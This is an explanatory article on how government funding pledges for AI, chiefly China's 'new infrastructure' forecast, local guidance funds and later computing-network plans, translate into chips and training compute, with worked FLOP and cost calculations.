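# State funding pledges for AI computing in the early 2020s: China and other countries

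## How a funding pledge becomes training compute

Around 2020, the governments of China and many other countries announced large sums for artificial intelligence (AI), including money for the computers that train AI models. The computing power used to train or run these models is called compute. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A pledge becomes compute only after someone pays out the money, buys chips and keeps them in use. Losses at these steps can make two pledges of equal size differ tenfold in the compute they produce.

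### What a training run is

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, and they start out random. During a training run, the computer passes text through the network in tokens (words or parts of words), compares the network's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It does this for hundreds of billions of tokens, usually over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of AI chips running in parallel. An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of matrix arithmetic. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model.

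The usual way of counting that total comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token forward through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. That makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

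The rule leaves out some smaller terms, which hardly matter for large models processing passages of ordinary length. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that the American company OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. For GPT-3, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the published total of 3.14 × 10^23.

Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula should include only the active parameters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection's model Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its main training phase. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about eleven times GPT-3's training compute. Using all 501 billion parameters would overstate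 the compute by a factor of about 21.

Compute mattered in 2020 because its effect had become predictable. Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew. Ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%, if researchers also chose a suitable model size. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 extended it by another two orders of magnitude with only slight deviation. These small gains in prediction brought large gains in what the model could do. Given a few examples and no special training, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test on which the best specialised system had scored 68%.

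Within limits, a larger budget could buy a better model. A 2020 essay, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, compared GPT-3's cost of about $5 million with the roughly $20 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent on capital investment, and argued that a project a hundred times larger was immediately affordable. It suggested that nation-states might fund projects beyond that scale, as the United States had funded the Apollo programme.

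The $5 million figure for training GPT-3 depends on assumptions about chip speed and rent. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda, Li assumed that Nvidia's V100 chip would run at 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would need 355 years to train the model, which would cost $4.6 million at the lowest rent available, $1.50 an hour. A year later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI had used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, each running at 2.46 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At the same rent, that comes to about $5.3 million. Li's estimate was close partly by luck, because it used a peak speed far below the chip's true peak but assumed that training would reach all of it, and these two errors nearly cancelled.

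Buying the machine also costs far more than renting it for two weeks. Ten thousand V100s at $10,000 apiece cost $100 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap across the leading models of the past decade. Buying the hardware cost ten to a hundred times as much as one training run, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, the paper estimates $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the training run. A government that builds a computer pays the purchase price and still has the computer after a training run. Dividing its budget by $5 million therefore doesn't show how many GPT-3s it could train, because that depends on how long the machine runs.

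### The steps from pledge to compute

Written as one formula, the steps are:

training compute = (H × g × d × a ÷ p) × s × u × t

The part in brackets is the number of chips bought, and the rest is what those chips do.

- H is the headline figure, the sum that officials or reporters attach to a programme, whoever is to pay it.
- g is the share of H that is public money, meaning spending from government budgets. Loans, state-company investment and private investment fall outside it.
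- d is the share of that public money that the government has paid out by the date in question.
- a is the share of the paid-out money that goes to AI hardware, counted here as the chips alone.
- p is the price of one chip.
- s is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).
- u is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the training run achieves.
- t is the running time, in seconds.

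The first four factors account for most of the reduction from pledge to training compute. A headline figure such as the 10 trillion yuan reported for China's "new infrastructure" programme has no fixed relation to any government's budget, so g has to come from other documents. It makes sense to put each payer's money through the formula separately, because a government doesn't control the private money and bank loans it includes in an announcement, even though they buy chips just as well as taxes do.

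Late payment also reduces a pledge's value, even if all the money eventually arrives, because the leading machines keep improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Even with ordinary values for each share, only a small part of a pledge may be spent on chips, because the shares multiply. If half of a pledge is public money, the government has paid out half of that, and two-fifths of the payments go on chips, then a tenth of the headline figure has been spent on chips.

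The formula implicitly assumes that all the chips work together on one model. Ten cities with 1,000 chips each have as much computing power in total as one city with 10,000, but in the same number of days, each of the ten can put at most a tenth as much compute into a single model.

### A worked example

A pledge of $100 million, if it were all public money, all paid out and all spent on chips, would buy 10,000 chips at $10,000 each. If each chip had a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the machine would peak at 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, it would do 3.75 × 10^17 FLOP of useful work a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine times the compute used to train GPT-3.

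That would have been a very large run in the early 2020s. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the most of any language model that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists. Less generous assumptions about the money change the picture quickly:

| Use of the $100 million | Chips | Compute in 90 days | In GPT-3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it buys chips | 10,000 | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.3 |
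| Half goes to buildings, networking and power | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 |
| A tenth reaches hardware, all of it chips | 1,000 | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.9 |

If only a tenth of the pledge is spent on hardware, and half of that on chips, the pledge buys 500 chips, enough for about half the compute used to train GPT-3.

The second row is more realistic than the first. Cottier and colleagues estimated that chips made up on average 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training runs, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Their figures exclude the building. Server prices support the same conclusion. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's massive A100 GPU isn't for you*, Nvidia's own server with eight V100s cost about $150,000 at launch, or nearly $19,000 per chip. At that price, a buyer with $100 million could have bought about 5,300 chips in servers if none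 of the money went to a network or building.

For the V100 chip itself, $10,000 is a reasonable middle figure over its lifetime, though somewhat high for mid-2020. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported in June 2020 that V100s were selling for around $7,500 and had fetched closer to $15,000 when demand was at its height. Microway, a hardware seller, listed the version with less memory at $10,664. At $7,500, the first row of the table would rise to about twelve GPT-3s. The speed used in the example, 1.25 × 10^14, matches the 125 teraflop/s that Nvidia's datasheet (2018) gives for the faster of the two V100 models.

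The date of purchase affects how much compute a pledge buys more than negotiating the price does. By June 2020 the V100's successor, the A100, was already selling for about $10,000, and Nvidia's datasheet gives its comparable peak as 312 teraflop/s. If the same $100 million had been spent on A100s, run in the same way, it would have bought enough compute to train GPT-3 about 23 times.

### Petaflop/s and number precision

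Governments and computing centres usually describe a machine by its speed in petaflop/s, where one petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP per second. Chinese sources write "petaflops" or just "P". The unit does not specify how many bits the computer uses to store each number, which can be 64, 32, 16 or fewer. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact, but a chip can move and multiply many more of them per second. Simulations of weather or nuclear physics often need 64 bits, whereas neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic and train well with 16.

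The V100 has a peak speed of 7.8 teraflop/s with 64-bit numbers, 15.7 with 32-bit numbers and 125 in its special circuits for neural networks, which multiply 16-bit numbers. If a ministry announces a machine of 100 petaflop/s, the machine would need 800 V100s if the ministry means 16-bit arithmetic, or about 12,800 if it means 64-bit. At the price in the worked example, the chips would cost $8 million in the first case and $128 million in the second.

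The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500 list, adds to the confusion because it uses a 64-bit test called LINPACK, in which the machine solves a huge set of linear equations. TOP500 (2020) put the Japanese machine Fugaku first in June 2020. Fujitsu (2020), which built it together with the research institute RIKEN, reported 415.5 petaflop/s on LINPACK and 1,421 on a related test that allows lower precision. Second place went to Summit in the United States, with 148.6 petaflop/s by the account of RIKEN (2020). Yet Summit contained 27,648 V100s, whose 16-bit peaks add up to nearly 3,500 petaflop/s, some 23 times its LINPACK score. (A small part of that gap has nothing to do with precision: LINPACK measures a speed, and a peak is only a theoretical maximum.)

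Since the A100, Nvidia has also advertised peak speeds "with sparsity", which are double the normal ones. They apply only if half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them, and ordinary training doesn't meet that condition. To get a usable peak for Nvidia's GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves the advertised 360 petaflop/s for a rack of 72 chips, which leaves 2.5 petaflop/s per chip.

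Pilz and colleagues avoid both problems by adding up the peak speeds of all the chips in a machine, without sparsity and at a stated precision. For the early 2020s, 16-bit precision suits this calculation because most large training runs then used it. A petaflop/s figure with no stated precision can't be used in the formula until someone identifies the machine's chips.

### Utilisation and occupancy

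No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips, and software adds further delays. Engineers measure the share of the peak that a run achieves as model FLOP utilisation, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines as the rate of useful model arithmetic divided by the combined peak of all the chips. The percentage means little unless the peak is given for a named precision.

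GPT-3's training run reached about 20%, based on the speed Patterson and colleagues reported. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Nvidia's later H100 chips and reached 38–43%, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its own estimates. The 30% in the worked example is therefore a middling guess. Replacing it with 20% or 40% changes the answer from nine GPT-3s to six or twelve, while different money shares can change it much more.

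Occupancy is the share of a computing centre's capacity that customers have rented or are using. People often call this "utilisation", but that word also refers to the share of a chip's peak speed that programs reach, which varies independently of occupancy. A centre can rent out every chip to customers whose programs reach 10% of peak speed, or have two-thirds of its capacity unused while a single well-tuned training job runs on the rest.

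Low occupancy reduces the running time in the formula. If the 10,000 chips in the worked example train models around the clock for a year at 30% utilisation, they deliver about 38 GPT-3s. If customers occupy only 30% of the capacity, the chips deliver about 11, or 9% of what they could deliver by running at peak speed all year. Some idleness is normal even in commercial data centres because, as Patterson and colleagues point out, they have to be big enough for the busiest hour.

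Chips in use are not necessarily training models. Patterson and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work is inference, the running of finished models for users. Training also includes small experiments and failed attempts, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. If all of that had to fit into the 90 days of the worked example, the final run would have used roughly two to eight times the compute used to train GPT-3.

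## China's "new infrastructure" programme and the 10 trillion yuan figure

The most quoted pledge of 2020 is China's 10 trillion yuan ($1.4 trillion) for what the government called "new infrastructure". A think tank reached that figure by adding up seven forecasts of what companies and governments together might invest by 2025, and no ministry announced it. Railways made up nearly half of the total, and AI about 2%.

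### How a forecast became a pledge

Mo and Huang (2020), in *Will "New Infrastructure" Jumpstart China's Economy?*, trace the term "new infrastructure" to a 2015 guideline from China's cabinet, which left it undefined. It became a slogan in early 2020, when the government was looking for ways to revive an economy that covid-19 had shut down. Xinhua's *"New infrastructure" to bring digital opportunities for Chinese economy* (2020) reported that on 4 March the Standing Committee of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for faster construction of new infrastructure such as 5G mobile networks and data centres. State television then listed seven areas: 5G, data centres, AI, the industrial internet (networks that connect factory equipment), ultra-high-voltage power lines, intercity and urban rail, and charging stations for electric cars. Mo and Huang regard the last three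 as traditional infrastructure.

The 10 trillion yuan figure came two weeks later, in *White Paper on the Development of "New Infrastructure"* from the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a government-backed think tank. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2020) estimated direct investment in each of the seven areas, mostly up to 2025, and their estimates add up to 9.96 trillion yuan. Their estimates of the further investment this would prompt in related industries come to about 17 trillion yuan.

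Other forecasts varied. *China bets on 'new infrastructure'*, Meinhardt's analysis for the German research institute MERICS, cites estimates of 10 to 17.5 trillion yuan from a government-affiliated think tank and a securities firm. The bank Morgan Stanley expected about $180 billion a year for eleven years. For 2020 alone, the broker Sinolink Securities forecast 1 trillion yuan. TechNode, a technology news site, reported this estimate in April and noted that China "has not announced official figures".

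As news outlets repeated CCID's estimate, they came to present it as a pledge by Xi Jinping. On 14 May Yicai Global credited the think tank and wrote that Chinese regions "are expected to spend" the money. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *China Has a New $1.4 Trillion Plan to Overtake U.S. in Tech* (2020) presented the estimate as a plan in its headline and referred in its opening to a "masterplan backed by President Xi Jinping himself". The full text, republished by the Indian news site ThePrint as *China's got a new plan to overtake the US in tech*, credits CCID about halfway down and mentions that the sum includes power lines and high-speed rail. A year later, Bloomberg's *Biden will need more than $52 billion to counter China in chips* omitted those details and described Xi as "pledging $1.4 trillion over six years" to lead in chips, AI and self-driving cars.

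Premier Li Keqiang (2020) set out the government's plans for the year in *Report on the Work of the Government* on 22 May 2020, the day after Bloomberg's story. In the text published by China Daily, the passage on investment gives priority to new infrastructure, urbanisation and major projects such as transport. Local governments could issue 3.75 trillion yuan of special bonds, and the central government set aside 600 billion yuan for investment. Both amounts were for projects of every kind, and the passage gives no figure for new infrastructure alone.

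By then the official definition no longer matched CCID's list either. On 20 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, had defined new infrastructure as a system built on information networks. *New Infrastructure* (Qi and Zhang, 2020) lists the fields the definition covered, which included 5G, satellite internet, cloud computing, blockchain, data centres and AI, but not railways. The definition left room for "smart transportation", but railways, the largest item in the 10 trillion yuan, had at best a doubtful place in the programme.

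### What the 10 trillion yuan contained

Wen and colleagues show how they calculated each number. In most cases they multiplied a quantity by a unit price or extended a growth rate.

| Area | Forecast (billion yuan) | Share | Basis of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercity and urban rail | 4,500 | 45% | 5,000 km of high-speed line a year at 150 million yuan per km |
| 5G | 2,500 | 25% | 5 million base stations at 500,000 yuan each |
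| Data centres (to 2022 only) | 1,500 | 15% | 2.2 million server racks at 700,000 yuan each |
| Industrial internet | 650 | 7% | A market of 611 billion yuan growing 13.3% a year |
| Ultra-high-voltage power lines | 500 | 5% | 16 lines under construction or awaiting approval, at 258 billion yuan, plus later ones |
| AI | 220 | 2% | About 100 billion for AI chips and 120 billion for sensors, cloud platforms and data services |
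| Car charging | 90 | 1% | 450,000 new charging points a year |

AI chips, the part that bears most directly on training compute, account for 100 billion yuan, or 1% of the total. This is about $14 billion, 140 times the budget in the worked example of the previous section. Wen and colleagues started from a Chinese AI chip market of 12.2 billion yuan in 2019 and assumed growth of 45% a year, which would bring annual sales to 113 billion yuan in 2025, about 100 billion more than in 2019. Their "new investment" therefore seems to be the increase in annual sales rather than total spending over the six years, which would be about 326 billion yuan. If so, the white paper's figure for AI chips is about a third of the spending implied by its own forecast. Correcting it would still leave AI chips at only about 3% of the total.

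The data-centre forecast has a similar problem. It is about 1.5 trillion yuan, the cost of 2.2 million racks (cabinets that hold servers) at 700,000 yuan each. Wen and colleagues described the 2.2 million as the number of racks China would add by 2022, and derived it from the 1.66 million racks China had at the end of 2017 and a growth rate of 33.4% a year. But 1.66 million times 1.334 is 2.2 million, which is the total after one year of growth. If the growth rate had held, China would have had about 7 million racks by the end of 2022, and would have added about 4.1 million of them in 2020–2022. At the same price, those would cost 2.8 trillion yuan, nearly twice the published forecast.

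Qi and Zhang, who repeat CCID's forecast for 2020–2022, explain that the unit price is for a rack of ten ordinary two-processor servers at about 50,000 yuan each. Software, networking, cooling and security equipment would bring the rack to between 500,000 and 800,000 yuan. Across that range, the total varies from 1.1 to 1.8 trillion yuan. A single Nvidia server with eight V100 chips cost over a million yuan, more than a full rack in the forecast. According to the white paper, these data centres were meant to meet China's growing need for data storage. It would therefore be a mistake to add the 1.5 trillion yuan to the AI portion and call the total AI computing.

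### Who was to pay

Wen and colleagues wanted most of the money to come from outside government. They recommended using public funds to guide investment and fill gaps, and advised against large-scale government investment. According to Meinhardt, Premier Li also insisted that private investment would be key.

Two internet companies made the best-known commitments. Tencent said in May 2020 that it would invest 500 billion yuan over five years in areas including cloud computing, AI and cybersecurity. Alibaba had promised 200 billion yuan over three years for data centres and other projects, as KrASIA reported. These pledges, which were as uncertain as government ones, add up to 7% of the 10 trillion yuan.

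China's three big state-owned telecom operators budgeted 180.3 billion yuan for 5G in 2020, according to TechNode. But they pay for base stations out of revenue and borrowing, so their spending isn't public money.

Local governments made the largest announcements, and it is hard to tell how much was new. Shanghai alone proposed 48 projects worth about 270 billion yuan over three years. The press added up provincial investment plans to get 34 trillion yuan and applied the new slogan to them. Most provinces, however, had published their plans before the Politburo meeting, as they do every year. Mo and Huang compared the plans with those of 2019 and found little sign of extra money. Beijing, Shanghai and Shandong together planned 7.45 trillion yuan of investment for 2020, against 7.31 trillion the year before. Mo and Huang also found that the finance ministry's register of public-private partnerships,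 which governments and companies fund jointly, listed projects worth 17.6 trillion yuan, of which only about 100 billion, or roughly 0.5%, was for new infrastructure.

The register doesn't cover everything governments buy, so 0.5% is not an estimate of the public share of the programme. But it is consistent with a remark TechNode cites from Liu Shijin, a former deputy head of the cabinet's research centre, that new infrastructure made up at most 10% of some local funding plans that year. A year later, cities were still working out how to finance their projects. Economic Information Daily's *Several Government Ministries Plan New Round of Supportive Measures* (2021) describes a plan in which Tianjin would use state-backed industry funds to attract other investors and encourage banks to lend.

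Meinhardt warned that the programme could end in overcapacity. By early March, 25 provincial-level regions had put new infrastructure into their work plans, with little coordination between them. After the 2008 financial crisis, a similar rush had left local governments and state companies with heavy debts for projects that earned little or nothing. Digital infrastructure carried an added risk because nobody knew how fast demand for it would grow. Wen and colleagues also cautioned against duplicate construction and a short-lived investment bubble.

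### Spending by 2025

There appears to be no public total for what the programme had cost by 2025, which is unsurprising because it never had an official budget or a fixed list of projects.

Qi and Zhang report CCID's estimate that investment in four of the seven areas reached about 1 trillion yuan in 2020, the first year, with 52% going to data centres, 27% to 5G, 11% to the industrial internet and 10% to AI. The data-centre part, 520 billion yuan, is almost exactly a third of the three-year forecast, so CCID may have calculated it from the forecast rather than from companies' accounts. The AI part, 100 billion yuan, is nearly half of what the white paper had expected over six years, which suggests that CCID had changed what it counted as AI.

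Later official figures cover different spending from the 2020 pledge. China Daily's *China plans major hike in big data investment* (2022) quotes an NDRC official who expected data-centre investment to grow by more than 20% a year in 2021–2025, and investment in "related fields" to exceed 3 trillion yuan in total. This was another forecast, and the related fields included telecom networks and energy. In January 2026 the China Securities Journal (2026) reported that companies owned by the central government had invested more than 10 trillion yuan in "strategic emerging industries" since 2021. This does not prove that China kept its 2020 pledge, because the figure includes whole industries such as new materials and biotechnology and leaves out private firms like Tencent and Alibaba.

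Physical output gives a better check, at least for the two largest items. CCID had expected about 5 million 5G base stations by 2025, and China had 4.838 million at the end of that year, according to Xinhua's *China's 5G base stations top 4.83 million by end of 2025* (2026). For rail, the forecast implied investment of 750 billion yuan a year. *China's railway investment facilitates growth* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that railway investment was 901.5 billion yuan in 2025, but this includes ordinary lines, and the year's 2,862 km of new high-speed track fell well short of the 5,000 km that CCID had assumed. As a forecast of investment from all sources, 10 trillion yuan may therefore have been roughly right. This tells us very little about AI, because rail and 5G made up 70% of the forecast.

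### From 2 trillion to 4 trillion yuan

Newer figures focus on computing, but officials and journalists have presented them similarly. In January 2025 the NDRC and two other agencies issued a guideline on national "data infrastructure". Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said it would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) makes clear that this investment covered networks and data security as well as computing.

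In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that China was preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over the next five years, or about $59 billion a year. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres.

The consultancy Trivium China replied the next day in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). It pointed to the January 2025 figure and called the sum "peanuts" beside the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026 alone. The claim that the plan is old news is plausible, but the matching totals do not quite prove it. Shen was predicting investment in data infrastructure generally, while Bloomberg's sources described a plan for data centres with state operators,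 starting more than a year later. The plan is indeed small beside the American spending, but the comparison sets a largely state-run project against private investment and leaves out what Chinese internet companies invest themselves.

Within weeks, the NDRC gave a figure that does include company money. On 31 July 2026 its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, told reporters that China's computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in 2026–2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) converts this to $589.2 billion, or about $118 billion a year, and adds that computing relies "mainly on enterprise investment". The private share could therefore be large, but Jiang gave no figure for the public share. The 2 trillion yuan may well be part of the 4 trillion, so adding them would probably count many data centres twice.

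Chinese reports of the press conference show that this, too, was an outside estimate. *Computing Network Construction to Bring 4 Trillion Yuan in New Direct Investment* (Liu, 2026) reports that Jiang said China plans to invest over 5 trillion yuan in power grids and about 5 trillion in underground pipes during the same five years. For computing networks, Jiang instead cited a calculation by "relevant institutions", without naming them. Xinhua's English report omitted the institutions and said only that the networks "are expected to receive" the money, much as accounts of the 2020 figure had come to omit the think tank.

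China's leaders adopted the "Six Networks" programme in April 2026. It covers grids, pipes, computing, water, next-generation communications and logistics. CCTV Finance's *Another Trillion-Yuan Investment Cycle Begins* (2026) reported that the NDRC expects investment in the six networks and related areas to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone. The 4 trillion yuan for computing averages 800 billion a year, about a ninth of that total. The 7 trillion includes spending on water mains, so attributing it all to AI would repeat the 2020 mistake of counting railways as AI spending.

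Computing has nonetheless become a bigger part of Chinese investment plans. The 2020 forecast allowed about 500 billion yuan a year for data centres, most of it for ordinary servers. The new forecast is 60% higher, and AI now drives much of the construction. Fear of waste has also persisted. Securities Times's *4 Trillion Yuan: A Clear Signal for Computing Networks* (2026) reports Jiang's warning that regions must not all rush into building computing networks at once. Jiang used the Chinese idiom *yi hong er shang*, which Wen and colleagues had also used to caution against a rush in March 2020.

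By September 2026, officials had shifted their attention to how much computing power the country had installed. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) put China's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2.185 million petaflop/s in June, up 177% from a year earlier. This total includes both private and public machines, and Xinhua does not specify the numerical precision used to measure it.

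## Chinese state investment funds and what they spent on AI

In 2018 the cities of Tianjin and Shanghai each announced a fund of 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, for AI. Because the governments themselves announced these funds, they were pledges in a sense that the 10 trillion yuan for "new infrastructure" was not. But neither city had set the money aside. Each hoped to raise it, largely from other investors, and Shanghai began with 10 billion yuan. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated on very generous assumptions that China's state-backed funds together invested $2–8 billion in AI in 2018.

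### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is a Chinese state-backed investment fund. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) uses hundreds of Chinese documents to describe how these funds work. A ministry, province or city creates the fund and announces a target size. It typically plans to supply 20–30% of the money from its own budget and seek the rest, known as "social capital", from companies and investors. A general partner chooses the investments, while limited partners supply money and share the gains or losses. Some funds buy stakes in companies directly. Others, called funds of funds, put money into smaller funds, which raise more from outsiders and then invest in companies.

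Outside investors need a reason to join, because the government wants the fund to back risky or slow projects. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American nonprofit research corporation, describes the usual offer. All the partners lose their investment if a company fails, but if it succeeds, the government takes only a fixed return and leaves the remaining profit to the others.

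Much "social capital" comes from state companies and state banks, although the term suggests private money. In four provincial funds in Shandong, for example, the government and provincial state companies together supplied 80.52% of the money. Only the part from government budgets is public money, although the state has influence over much of the rest.

A fund's announced size is a target for the total capital it will raise, and most funds miss it. According to Luong and colleagues, China had 1,741 guidance funds by early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. Wei and colleagues (2023, *The China Quarterly*) counted more than 1,800 funds by 2021 and also found that the capital raised fell well short of the targets. Some targets were never plausible. Acharya and Arnold cite a fund in Hubei province with a target of 1 trillion yuan, about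 a third of the province's annual output.

Funds of funds widen the gap between the announced total and the public money behind it. Shanghai's finance bureau reviewed one such fund, which the city set up in 2017 with 1 billion yuan to modernise local industry. The fund committed 892 million yuan to 16 other funds with a combined planned size of 22.7 billion, so the city's money made up about 4% of the planned total.

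Most funds also plan to spend their capital over as long as ten years, so they invest much less each year than their target amount. If a fund with a target of 100 billion yuan raises 43% of it and invests evenly over ten years, it invests 4.3 billion yuan a year. If the sponsoring government supplied 20–30% of the money raised, about 1 billion yuan of each year's investment is public money, or 1% of the target.

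### Tianjin and Shanghai

Tianjin announced its plan in May 2018. China Daily reported that the 100 billion yuan was for industries such as intelligent robots, hardware and software, including 30 billion for smart devices and the modernisation of traditional industries. According to *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a news report reposted by the data-centre company Chayora, the city would raise the money from financial organisations in China and abroad, private enterprises and "other market players" rather than pay for everything itself.

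A year earlier, Tianjin had announced an even larger fund on similar terms. Caixin Global's *Tianjin Jumps On Industry-Fund Bandwagon* (2017) describes the Haihe Industry Fund, which aimed for 500 billion yuan across ten established industries and seven emerging ones. The city was to contribute 20 billion yuan, or 4% of the target.

Tianjin doesn't appear to have published how much its AI fund raised or invested. The visible activity is much smaller than the pledge. The investor database Altss lists 16 investments by the Haihe fund in all fields, and one exit, from the chip designer Hygon in 2022. Such databases miss deals, so the actual number of investments may be higher. In late 2025 the city's economic development zone announced a fund of 1.2 billion yuan for AI, new energy and new materials, according to its website (TEDA, 2025). The following spring, a district of Tianjin registered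 an AI fund of 1 billion yuan, according to Taibo's *Tianjin Nankai District Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Innovation Industry Fund established* (2026). Each of these funds is about a hundredth of the size of the one the city announced in 2018.

In September 2018, Xinhua's *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI* (2018) reported that the city planned a fund of "about 100 billion yuan". The fund opened eleven months later with 10 billion yuan and plans to grow to 100 billion (He, 2019, *Shanghai launches AI investment fund*). State companies such as Guosheng Group and Lingang Group led it with private equity firms such as Yunfeng Capital. On the day it opened, banks and the AI company Yitu also signed agreements with the city for 50 billion yuan of credit. It is unclear whether the fund ever grew beyond its first 10 billion.

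In 2024 Shanghai announced another 100 billion yuan. The city's state-assets regulator said that this sum covered funds for chips, biomedicine and "future industries" as well as AI. The AI fund is 22.5 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guide for foreign investors. That is less than a quarter of the city's first pledge, made six years earlier.

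City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, reported in January 2026 that the city company behind these newer funds had invested 41 billion yuan since July 2024. It gave no figure for AI alone. If AI's share of the investment matched its share of the capital, it would have received about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in a year and a half. Also in January 2026, the funds chose 17 smaller funds to support, six of them in AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) puts the city funds' contribution at 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the combined size of 22.89 billion.

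Cities still announce a fund's full planned size first. Shanghai's Pudong district launched a 2 billion yuan AI seed fund in July 2025, but the first instalment was 500 million yuan (Pudong government, *Pudong launches fund to boost AI industry*, 2025). Guangzhou's 20 billion yuan AI fund limits the city's own contribution to 35% (Song, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, 2026).

### From fund targets to AI investment

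Acharya and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to estimate how much money reached AI companies through such funds. They selected 48 large funds that seemed to focus on AI or on strategic or emerging technologies, then reduced the total in three steps.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of the 48 funds | Announced sizes, late 2018 | $628 billion |
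| Money raised | At most a third of the target | $209 billion |
| Money invested in 2018 | A fifth of the money raised | About $40 billion |
| Money invested in AI | 5–20% of the money invested | $2–8 billion |

The one-third figure describes Chinese guidance funds as a whole. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, gives the same underlying numbers, $530 billion raised towards a goal of $1.7 trillion. One-third may be a little low as an upper limit. Using the 43% that Luong and colleagues found for early 2020 would make the final range about $3–11 billion.

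The other two assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The national fund for the chip industry spent a fifth of its money a year, a pace that Acharya and Arnold call unusually fast. Guidance funds typically spend theirs over ten years, which would halve the estimate. For the last step, they had no data on what the funds bought, so they assumed that the funds were about twice as focused on AI as China's public research programmes. They suspected the true amount was below their upper limit of $8 billion.

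Colvin and colleagues reached a similar limit using figures for start-up investment. Investors worldwide put about $20 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, and Chinese firms received 29% of AI venture funding, which gives roughly $6 billion. That total includes private money, so guidance funds can't have put more than that into start-ups. The top of the $2–8 billion range is therefore doubtful but still possible, because guidance funds also invest in established companies and industrial parks, which start-up figures may leave out.

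Only part of the $2–8 billion was public money. If governments supplied their usual 20–30%, between $0.4 billion and $2.4 billion came from their budgets. Companies could spend the money on salaries, marketing or anything else, so only some of it bought computers.

### Public research spending

Acharya and Arnold also estimated AI spending from government research budgets, which are separate from the investment funds. China's finance ministry reported 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of public research and development spending in 2018 but did not list AI separately. They therefore measured how much of two programmes that publish project descriptions concerned AI, and applied those shares to the national totals.

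The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such research. A search for terms such as "machine learning" found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the grants in the database. In the foundation's own accounts, AI's share was 1.2%, or 3.2% including automation.

Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs as their proxy for applied research and development, and examined 594 sub-projects in the programmes' calls for proposals. Under a strict standard, which required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, 22 qualified. When they also counted robotics and anything "smart" or autonomous, the number rose to 85. These sub-projects accounted for 3% of funding under the strict standard and 13% under the broader one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because many "smart" projects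 probably spent most of their funds on hardware and involved little AI research.

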